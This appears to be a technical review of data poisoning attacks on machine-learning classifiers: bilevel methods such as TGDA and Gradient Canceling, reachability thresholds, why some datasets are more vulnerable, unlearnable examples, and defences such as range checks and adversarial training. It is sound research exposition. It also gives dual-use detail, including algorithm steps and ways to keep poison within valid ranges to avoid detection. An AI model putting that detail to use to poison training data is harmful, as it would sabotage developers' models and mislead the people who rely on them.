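The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second is hard to compute because it measures how the outcome of an entire training run would change if the poison changed slightly.

We can calculate this factor by hand for a simple model that consists of one number, w, trained to minimise half the sum of squared distances to nine clean values and one poison value, z. The best w, written w\*, is the average of all ten values, so raising z by 1 raises w\* by 0.1.

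The general formula comes from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero once training has finished. If the attacker changes the poison by a small amount dz, the gradient stops being zero, and further training moves the weights by some amount dw until it is zero again. This condition is

f_wz dz + H dw = 0, which gives dw = −H⁻¹ f_wz dz.

f_wz measures how the poison changes the training gradient, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. In the example of the average, f_wz = −1 and H = 10, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.1.

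The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The clean data keep the weights from moving far in directions where the loss curves steeply, but a little poison can move them a long way where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this, so an attacker can concentrate the poison's effect on the directions in which the weights move most easily, while random label noise is added without regard to curvature.

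### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Calculating H⁻¹ directly is impractical for all but the smallest models. Even logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 weights, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), avoids the full matrix because the attacker needs only the product of H⁻¹ and one vector, the gradient of the validation loss. A standard method, conjugate gradient, approximates this product by repeatedly multiplying H by trial vectors, which a computer can do without computing all of H.

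The two players move in turn, repeatedly. The attacker uses the formula above to take one step that raises the validation loss, and then the simulated developer takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean data and the current poison. The formula is exact only for a fully trained model, so it gives an estimate during the attack. At the end, Lu and colleagues train a new model from scratch on the clean data plus the finished poison and measure its test accuracy.

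Earlier attacks computed poison examples one at a time. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce them all. It takes a clean training image and its label and returns an altered image with the same label, known as clean-label poison. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights rather than individual pixels, and the computing time hardly depends on the amount of poison.

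The generator first learns to reproduce its input, which disguises the poison by keeping it close to real images. This step also increases the damage. Without it, the poison lowered accuracy by 0.26 points instead of 2.79 for logistic regression, and by 0.41 instead of 1.11 for the convolutional network.

Lu and colleagues also tested how much of the damage came from anticipating retraining. When they froze the simulated developer's model during the attack, the poison lowered accuracy by 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network. With one developer step per attacker step, the drops were 2.38 and 1.01, and with 20 developer steps per attacker step, they were 2.79 and 1.50. Taking 20 attacker steps per developer step did slightly more damage (3.06 and 1.71) but needed ten times as much computation.

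### How much damage at ε = 3%?

The main comparison is between this attack and a simple label flip, with three poison images for every 100 clean ones. The drops are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Drop from label flip | Drop from TGDA | Hours to compute TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 |
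| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 |

The gap is small for logistic regression, where flipping labels does more than half as much damage as the computed poison, but it is much larger for neural networks. Flipping labels caused ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, to make 16 extra mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The computed poison caused 554, which more than doubled the error rate. A flexible network can tolerate contradictory labels, but that flexibility seems to give it little protection against altered images that change the weights in a coordinated way.

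All the MNIST drops are still smaller than the poison ratio ε of 3%, and the largest drop on CIFAR-10 is less than twice that ratio. Lu and colleagues had hoped for an accuracy drop far larger than ε. Adding more poison increased the damage only modestly, and at large values of ε the accuracy drop was well below ε.

The label flip in this table follows a fixed rule, y ← 10 − y, rather than adding random noise. The rule turns a 1 into a 9 and a 2 into an 8. Taken literally, it also leaves each 5 unchanged and gives each 0 a label that does not exist, so the flip may have been slightly weaker than the 3% ratio suggests. At this ratio, the pattern of errors probably makes little difference to the networks, because the correct label still outnumbers the wrong one by more than 30 to 1.

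At ε = 100%, the pattern of label flips should matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues report that a label flip of this size lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.1 points and the convolutional network's by 0.07. These small drops are puzzling if they used the same rule, because the true and false labels for most digits would have been equally common, and the training data should not have favored the true one. Random labels would explain the result, since the correct label would then remain far more common than any other.

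### Older attacks and larger datasets

The same tests included several earlier computed attacks, and most of them barely worked on neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues' 2017 back-gradient attack, which estimates the effect of training by following a limited number of gradient steps, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.53 points but that of the convolutional network by only 0.09. An improved version of the attack that maximises the training loss matched TGDA on logistic regression, with a drop of 2.79 points, but lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.06. MetaPoison, a method designed for targeted attacks, did better, lowering the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.05 points.

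Some of these attacks looked far stronger in their original experiments, which used small training sets. Lu and colleagues reran the support vector machine attack and the back-gradient attack on MNIST's 1s and 7s, keeping ε at 3% while adding clean data. Both attacks weakened as the training set grew, even though the number of poison images grew with it. One plausible reason is that a few dozen clean images don't determine the boundary well, so a well-placed example can easily move it. The single image that raised the error to 15–20% is therefore a poor guide to what 1% of poison would do to a large dataset.

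Small training sets also made it hard to see how much computation poison images require, whereas the label flip requires none. At ε = 3%, a training set of 1,000 images needs 30 poison images, but one of 42,000 needs 1,260. For the convolutional network, computing those 1,260 one at a time with the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, compared with 75 hours for TGDA. Even TGDA needs a lot of computation for large models. To poison ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues had to split the dataset into eight parts and run them on eight graphics processors at once.

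### Better gradients make stronger poison

The 2022 results depended on how well the attacker could estimate the effect of training, and later work has improved the estimate. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaced the conjugate-gradient step with an approximation that treats each layer of the network separately, which breaks the Hessian into blocks small enough to invert directly. At the same ε = 3%, the drop rose from 2.78 points to 5.40 for logistic regression on MNIST, from 1.48 to 3.99 for a small fully connected network, and from 2.04 to 3.44 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Computing time also fell from 7.3 hours to 3.2 for the fully connected network and from 21.5 to 6.2 for the convolutional one.

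Liao and colleagues traced the improvement to conjugate gradient's inaccuracy on large problems. In a linear test case with 10 weights, ten rounds of the method approximated the inverse Hessian with an error below 0.1%. With 500 weights the error was about 8%, while the layer-by-layer approximation's error stayed below 1%. Real networks have far more weights, so the original attack probably used rather inaccurate gradients.

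Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoided the approximation in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. A training run is a long sequence of calculations, so a computer can apply the chain rule backwards through every step and find exactly how each poison pixel affected the final model. The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, and storing all of them would take too much memory. Their method stores only a few and recreates the others when needed by rerunning parts of the training.

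Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with computed ones lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Under the same limits on pixel values, Gradient Canceling, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2023, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This result has two qualifications. Exact gradients are useless for attacking an ordinary training procedure, because its outcome changes erratically when the data change slightly. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the network and its training to make the outcome vary smoothly, which a real attacker could not do to someone else's model. The finished poison still reduced the accuracy of a standard version of the network from 92.8% to 82.6%. They also let the attack alter the labels, including by splitting one label between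 several classes, and many real datasets could not record such a label.

Nobody knows how close these attacks come to the worst possible poison. Gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, and a higher one may exist elsewhere. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats poisoning even a model as simple as logistic regression as a global optimisation problem, and notes that an earlier computed attack on feature selection methods had not been proven optimal. The drops measured so far are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve with the same amount of poison.

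## Is there a minimum amount of poison?

For some kinds of model, an attacker needs a minimum amount of poison to make the model learn any particular set of bad weights, but there seems to be no minimum for doing some damage. In a 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues studied which weights an attacker can make a model learn.

They started from a puzzle in their earlier results. On MNIST at ε = 3%, their TGDA attack changed the weights of logistic regression by 2.45 times their original size, but accuracy fell by only 2.79 points. Directly changing the weights by an amount equal to their original size lowered accuracy by 70.87 points, and even a random change of that size lowered it by 67.69. Poison can change the weights only through training, which also fits them to the clean data. Either the existing attacks were poor, or poisoning could not produce some bad weights.

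### Weights that poison can reach

Training settles where the average gradient is zero, because gradient descent then has no reason to move the weights. Suppose an attacker has chosen target parameters w, a particular bad set of weights. Write g(μ) for the mean gradient on the clean data at w, and g(ν) for the mean gradient on the poison. Lu and colleagues call w reachable if some poison makes the two cancel:

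g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0.

Because w is bad, training on the clean data moves the weights away from it, and the poison has to cancel this effect. A larger ε makes this easier because each poison example has to contribute less.

For least-squares regression, which minimises squared errors, any ε above zero is enough. The gradient for one example is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the model's prediction (the weighted sum of the inputs) and y is the example's actual value. The gradient grows without limit as y moves away from the prediction, so a few extreme examples can balance any amount of clean data. The simplest case is an average. If 1,000 measurements are all 0, adding a single value of 5,005 moves the average to 5.

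Limiting the values restores a minimum. If no measurement can exceed 10, the attacker needs 1,000 measurements of 10 to move the average to 5, which is ε = 100%.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression has a minimum even without a limit on the inputs. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and multiply each input by its label, so that the model classifies an example correctly when t = ⟨w, x⟩ is positive. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and its gradient is

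−x / (1 + eᵗ).

The fraction 1/(1 + eᵗ) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. An example that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no effect on the weights, however extreme its input.

To get the threshold, multiply both sides of the cancellation condition by w. The clean data contribute ⟨w, g(μ)⟩, which measures how fast the clean loss rises if all the weights grow in proportion. If this number is positive, the poison has to contribute an equal negative amount. One poison example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is 0 at t = 0, about −0.28 at t = 1.28, and only −0.03 at t = 5. Its lowest possible value is −W(1/e) ≈ −0.2785, where W is Lambert's function (W(a) is the number v for which v·eᵛ = a). With ε poison examples per clean one, the poison can contribute at most 0.2785ε, so the attacker needs at least

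τ = max{⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0}.

This is the reachability threshold, τ. Below it, no poison can make training settle at w. Lu and colleagues prove that above it, copies of a single well-placed example are enough, provided that the attacker may use any input. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, τ is zero and any amount of poison is enough. Calculating τ requires no training, only the target parameters and the clean data.

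They checked the formula on a toy dataset of 200 points in four clusters, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. For target parameters that misclassify every point, their attack reduced accuracy to zero only when ε reached τ.

### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the model has one weight, w, and every clean example has x = 1 after its input is multiplied by its label. Any positive weight classifies all the examples correctly, and any negative weight misclassifies them all. An attacker chooses w = −0.1 as the target.

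At that weight, each clean example has a gradient of −1/(1 + e⁻⁰·¹) = −0.525. Multiplying by w gives 0.0525, and dividing by 0.2785 gives τ ≈ 0.19. The poison works best at t = wx = 1.28, so x ≈ −12.8. A poison example there has a gradient of about 2.78, and 0.19 × 2.78 ≈ 0.525, which cancels the clean gradient.

The poison is nearly 13 times as far from zero as the clean data, so a simple range check would catch it. If the developer rejects everything outside the range from −1 to 1, the best remaining position is x = −1, where the gradient is only 0.475. The attacker then needs ε = 0.525/0.475 ≈ 1.11, about six times as much poison. The same calculation for other targets gives these figures:

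| Target weight w | Threshold τ | Position of the poison | ε needed if x must stay between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |
| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −1 | 2.6 | −1.28 | 2.72 |

All three targets misclassify every clean example, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. When the weight is near zero, the model's predicted probabilities are close to 50%. At w = −0.01, for example, it assigns the correct label a probability of 49.8%, which accuracy counts as an error regardless of how narrow the margin is. An attacker who can use outliers of any size can therefore make this model misclassify every clean example with an arbitrarily small amount of poison, by choosing a negative target close enough to zero.

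With the range check, the attacker always needs more poison than there is clean data. The check greatly increases the amount needed for the hesitant targets, which depend on extreme outliers, but barely changes it for w = −1, where the poison was already close to the normal range. Real data are more spread out than in this example, with some points near the boundary, so an attacker can usually do partial damage with much less poison.

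*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes the same trade-off for attackers who want to avoid detection. Poisoned examples that are harder to notice each have less effect, so the attack needs more of them, but it can still work.

A limited range can also make it possible to calculate the worst case. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error for a regression that predicts a number's position in a sorted list. In tests with 10% poison on lists of various lengths, an actual attack caused on average more than 91% of the error that the bound allows. Such a tight bound is unusual, and it applies to a very simple model.

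### Gradient Canceling

The condition for reachability also suggests a way to compute poison. Lu and colleagues call their version Gradient Canceling, and it refines an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Choose target parameters by changing a trained model's weights directly, in the direction that raises its loss, up to a set limit.
2. Calculate the clean data's mean gradient g(μ) at those weights.
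3. Start from randomly chosen clean images and adjust their pixels by gradient descent to make ‖g(μ) + ε g(ν)‖² as small as possible. The labels stay the same.

The target stays fixed throughout, so the attacker avoids the two-level problem.

The tests followed the same procedure as the TGDA tests. They used the same MNIST models, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points.

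| Dataset and model | Drop at the target parameters | τ | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% | ε = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
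| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At ε = 3%, these drops were 2.5 to 9 times as large as those from TGDA and at least twice the poison ratio. At ε = τ, the poisoned models did almost as badly as the target parameters.

The thresholds in the table come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results best. For c classes, the proven threshold has W((c − 1)/e) in the denominator. This lowers the threshold by a factor of about four for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 for TinyImageNet, to between roughly 0.1 and 0.6 for these five targets, which is still well above 3%.

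For neural networks, an attack must meet the threshold to reach its target, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. The derivation uses only the gradient of the last layer, and the gradients of all the earlier layers have to cancel too. Even if they do, training may not end up at the target, because a network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero.

### Damage below the threshold

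The attack did most of its damage with far less poison than the threshold τ. With ε = 10%, less than a tenth of τ, logistic regression lost 63.83 of a possible 70.87 points. The poison was too weak to bring training to the target parameters, but it moved the weights far enough toward them to cause this loss.

Each threshold applies to one set of target parameters, and many other sets may be nearly as harmful and much easier to reach. Lu and colleagues showed this by halving the target parameters, which left their accuracy unchanged, as in the worked example. At ε = 3%, halving lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 for logistic regression and increased the accuracy drop from 22.97 to 44.11 points. For the convolutional network, τ fell from 0.98 to 0.42, and the accuracy drop increased from 9.55 to 12.03 points. To prove that 3% poison is harmless, a developer would have to rule out every bad set of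 weights, and nobody has found a practical way to do that.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests instead that small amounts of poison do small amounts of damage, with no threshold. It assumes a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, and poison whose content stays the same as its share λ changes. The poison moves the weights by −λH⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian from the previous section and g is the difference between the poison's mean gradient and the clean data's. This distance is proportional to λ, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of the distance. Tripling a small λ therefore multiplies the damage by about nine.

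An attacker who uses more extreme examples as λ shrinks breaks the assumption that the poison's content stays fixed. The square law also failed in experiments with language models, where the damage grew as a non-integer power of λ that changed with model size and training time. One suggested explanation is that rare but influential examples are responsible.

The drops from Gradient Canceling also depend on outliers, because the poison used for the table could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean images, the drop at ε = 3% roughly halved for logistic regression, to 11.28 points, and fell to 5.87 points for the convolutional network. Engstrom and colleagues also found the attack weak under pixel limits on CIFAR-10, so the 13.73-point drop for ResNet-18 applies to a developer who doesn't check pixel values.

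The attacker also has to know the model's design and have the clean training data, since both go into g(μ). Few outsiders would have either, but a developer has both and can easily calculate τ. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, adapted τ to targeted attacks and used it to predict which wrong label an attacker could most easily make a model give to a particular test image.

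### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The same amount of poison can be almost harmless on one dataset and ruinous on another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks against linear classifiers at ε = 3%, with no defences but with poison restricted to valid inputs. The four attacks usually did similar amounts of damage to a given dataset, but the datasets differed widely. These are the results of the best attack on a linear support vector machine:

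| Dataset | Clean error | Accuracy drop (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

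Suya and colleagues propose that a dataset resists poison if its classes are far apart and compact, and if the attacker has little room for outliers. The last two columns show these properties, measured along the direction that the clean model uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation within them, and the permitted range is how far apart two valid inputs can be. On Enron, the separation is only 1% of the permitted range, compared with 23% for the digits 1 and 7, so a valid but extreme email can have far more influence than an ordinary one.

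They proved that in a simple case, where each class forms a bell curve on a line with the same width and the same number of examples, the best possible attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. Enough poison reverses the classifier, so it gives most examples the opposite label. A smaller amount only shifts the boundary, which does less harm when few examples lie near it.

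For general data they proved an upper limit on the error of the poisoned model:

error ≤ L + ε · ℓ(R),

where L is the clean model's loss on clean data, R is the permitted range, and ℓ(R) is the loss on an example that is wrong by that much. With the usual loss for a support vector machine, ℓ(R) = 1 + R. If L = 0.05 and ε = 3%, a range of 2 limits the error to 14%, but a range of 10 allows up to 38%. This is a real guarantee against every attack, unlike the drops from experiments. It is often too loose to be useful, though, because a range of 40 already puts the limit above 100%.

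Low error on clean data doesn't indicate that a dataset is hard to poison. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but the same amount of poison then raised it by 33.1 points. Adult has by far the highest clean error in the table, yet it is among the hardest datasets to poison.

On Enron, filtering outliers narrowed the permitted range and raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11. This helped only somewhat, as the best attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The classes overlapped as much as before, so even moderate poison could move the boundary past many emails.

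Better features can move the classes further apart. In another test, the linear classifier distinguished trucks from ships using features from networks at different stages of training. The poison did less damage when the features were better, and the accuracy drop had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two ratios. The evidence across datasets is also correlational, and the proofs cover only linear models.

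### Poisoning a classifier on pre-trained features

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, attacked classifiers that add a newly trained final layer to a frozen pre-trained network. They assumed the frozen network was trustworthy and poisoned only the final layer's training data. They trained this layer to classify CIFAR-10 images using features from either of two networks, one pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, both without labels.

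At ε = 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points with the CIFAR-10 features (from 89.71% to 60.17%) and by 39.35 points with the ImageNet features (from 93.03% to 53.68%). But the poison images looked like noise, and their pixel values were about 100 and 290 times as large as normal ones, respectively. When the attack had to keep pixel values in the normal range and stay close to real images, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points, respectively.

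To find out where the difficulty lay, Lu and colleagues added poisoned features directly to the final layer's training data instead of making images. This lowered accuracy by 36.61 and 43.02 points with much smaller deviations from normal values. Harmful features are thus easy to compute, but an attacker who can supply only images has to find ones that produce those features.

They then developed a method called feature matching. It starts with the real image whose features are most similar to the harmful ones and alters it to make them more similar, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. The drops were 6.30 points with the CIFAR-10 features and 21.53 with the ImageNet features. Outliers again caused most of the second drop. Of the 1,500 poison images, 181 had abnormally large pixel values, and without them the drop was 7.21 points.

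With 3% poison, accuracy still falls by seven points, more than twice the poison ratio, so frozen features don't make a classifier immune. All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the frozen network, which is more plausible here than in other settings because many developers download the same public models.

### Fresh poison at every training step

The thresholds above assume that the attacker prepares all the poison once, before training starts. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies a much stronger attacker, who sees the model's current weights and adds new poison to every batch. This could happen where many participants contribute data while a shared model trains. At each step, the attacker computes a harmful gradient and then searches for images that produce a similar one.

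With ordinary gradient descent and a poison share of λ = 1%, three out of four training runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 diverged (the loss rose and did not recover). Every poison image had valid pixel values. Reachability doesn't limit this attack, because the attacker doesn't need training to converge.

The attack did not cause a collapse when the developer used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each step and so prevents sudden large changes. It only made training slower and slightly worse. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% after 4 passes through the data. With λ = 20%, the most disruptive version of the attack delayed the best result to the 34th pass and lowered it to 61.2%. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the attack on ordinary gradient descent weakened when the poison had to resemble real images, and that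 a developer could limit the damage by stopping training early.

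## What happens when every training example is altered?

In unlearnable examples, every training image carries a small perturbation. Because no clean data is left to counteract it, changes too faint to notice can reduce a network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed this method to protect photos that people publish online. An intruder who could overwrite a developer's whole dataset could use the same method for sabotage.

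Most experiments use CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Each number can usually change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. The labels stay correct. The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern for all the images in a class.

### Error-minimising noise

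Huang and colleagues' noise makes the training images easier to classify. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they look for

min over w, min over δ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w),

where δᵢ is the perturbation of image i and none of its entries exceeds 8/255 in either direction.

A network learns from its errors, so a faint pattern that helps it predict the correct label can harm its training. Once the network gives that label a probability p close to 1, the gradient of the loss, −log p, is close to zero, and little moves the weights towards recognising the object.

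The computation alternates between the network and the images:

1. Train a ResNet-18 for ten steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Hold the weights fixed and change every pixel value of each image in the direction that lowers the loss, in 20 steps of 0.8/255, without exceeding the limit.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.

The network trains for only a few steps per round, presumably because it would otherwise learn the objects and leave little error for the noise to reduce. For class-wise noise, the changes accumulate in one pattern per class, which can be computed from a fifth of the images. Computing class-wise noise took about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, and sample-wise noise about 60%.

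A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached a test accuracy of 19.93% with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, compared with about 95% on clean data. Random guessing gives 10%. Three other networks trained on images with the same sample-wise noise reached between 19% and 29%, so the owner of the images does not need to know which model someone will train.

### Random noise of the same size

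Unoptimised noise does little harm if each image gets different noise. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) found that such noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 90.52%. But *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy fell from 94.37% to 10.03% when all the images in a class got the same random noise.

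Such faint noise can dominate a picture because its effect adds up across thousands of values. Suppose a class's pattern changes each of a picture's 3,072 values by 8/255, up or down at random. A detector can add the values that the pattern raises and subtract the ones it lowers. The pattern then contributes 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 to the total. A picture whose values typically differ from their average by 0.25 contributes about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14, in either direction. If each image has its own separate noise, there is no common pattern to detect, so the effects largely cancel out, as they do with random labels.

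However, Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on images with class-wise random noise first learned something about the objects and lost it only after about 15 passes through the data, so a developer with clean validation images could stop training before then. Error-minimising noise, by contrast, kept accuracy below 23% throughout training.

### Three other kinds of noise

Fowl and colleagues computed noise in the opposite direction by freezing a network trained on clean data and altering each image to raise that network's loss. This is the standard way to fool a trained model. They then trained new networks on the altered images with the original labels. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 6.25%, which is worse than guessing.

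This error-maximising noise adds features of the wrong class. A picture of a dog might gain faint features that networks associate with cats, while its label remains "dog". A network trained on such pictures classifies ordinary cats as dogs. To check this, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class the frozen network assigned to it, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The noise therefore has much the same effect as wrong labels, even though every label looks correct to a person.

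Huang and colleagues found that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not prevent learning. They computed the noise in 20 steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and accounted for the random crops and flips that developers apply during training. These differences in method probably explain their different results.

In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced autoregressive noise, which can be computed without a neural network. Each value is a weighted sum of neighbouring values, and each class has its own weights. The noise differs from image to image but follows the same local rule within a class, and convolutional networks are good at detecting such rules.

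Yuan and Wu's neural tangent generalisation attack (2021) was meant to work against any network. It relies on a theoretical result about extremely wide networks, whose training depends only on how similar the inputs are to each other by the measure

K(x, x′) = average of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output, the gradients are with respect to its weights, and the average runs over random starting weights. K is called the neural tangent kernel. With it, an attacker can calculate what a trained network would predict without simulating the training, and can adjust the training images to make those predictions worse.

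### Does the network learn a shortcut?

Yu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that all such noise works as a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label during training but is missing from ordinary pictures. They found that a linear classifier could identify the class from the perturbation alone, and that artificial patterns with this property also ruined training.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the idea in two ways on ResNet-18. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. They also kept the features the network had learned from altered images and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. If the network had learned only a shortcut, its features should be no more useful than those of an untrained network, which gave 35.97% accuracy. The last column shows the best result from any point in training.

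| Noise | Test accuracy | Linear classifier on the noise alone | New final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 100% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 100% | 34.09% |
| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 100% | 69.99% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 39.58% | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 100% | 57.12% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 100% | 66.79% |

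Error-minimising noise fits the shortcut explanation well, since the network learned almost nothing else. Autoregressive noise shows that the pattern does not have to be linear. It was very damaging, even though a linear classifier identified its classes less reliably than those of the clean pictures (53.88%). A two-layer convolutional network can tell these perturbations apart, so they still fit a broader version of the explanation, in which the pattern only has to be simple for the kind of network that learns it.

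Error-maximising noise fits this explanation less well, because the network's features kept improving throughout training even as its test accuracy stayed below chance. That result agrees better with Fowl and colleagues' account, in which the network learns real features but associates them with the wrong labels. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and then deteriorated.

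Retraining the final layer shows what the network learned, but it is a weak remedy. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy by training a network on 5,000 clean images alone.

A shortcut can also make the noise detectable. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, fitted linear classifiers to whole altered images, the only data an outsider would have. The classifiers fitted 99.98% of the training images with error-minimising noise and 99.79% of those with neural tangent noise, compared with 48.04% of clean images. A developer who saw a linear classifier fit this well would have reason to be suspicious. This check would miss autoregressive noise, because the classifiers fitted only 48.75% of the images with it.

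### When some of the data stays clean

The effect largely disappears if even a fifth of the images remain clean. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared training on the mixture with training on the clean images alone.

| Share altered (λ) | Clean part only | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | – | – |
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 94.24% |
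| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 92.99% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 91.10% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.23% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% | 16.42% |

The pattern doesn't help classify the clean images, so the network has to learn the objects. The altered images then neither help nor harm it much. A saboteur would have done more damage by deleting 80% of the images than by altering them. Adding altered images without removing any clean ones does even less damage. Lu and colleagues found that at ε = 3%, error-minimising noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points.

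The result looks better for an owner who wants to keep pictures out of someone's model, because a developer gains little by including them, although the gain is sometimes larger. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) tested eight kinds of noise at λ = 80%, and adding the altered images raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points over training on the clean part alone. Accuracy on the clean part alone was only 77.36%, so the training settings may account for some of the gain.

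Owners can still protect a whole class. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the network failed to recognise birds but learned the other nine classes normally. Training on clean images of the other classes does not teach the network what a bird looks like.

### Adversarial training

The most reliable countermeasure is adversarial training, which developers originally used to protect finished models from altered inputs. Each training step perturbs the images, within a limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

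This works because the clean picture lies within reach of the altered one. If δ turned the clean image x into x + δ, then adding −δ turns it back. As long as the perturbations a used in training can be as large as δ,

max over a of ℓ(x + δ + a, y; w) ≥ ℓ(x, y; w).

If a network keeps the left side low, its loss on the clean training image must also be low, even though it was never trained on that image. With a limit of 8/255, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached between 84% and 87% accuracy on every kind of noise in the table above. The same training on clean data gave 87.16%.

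Adversarial training reaches 87% accuracy, compared with 94% for ordinary training, and requires much more computation. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger drop on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

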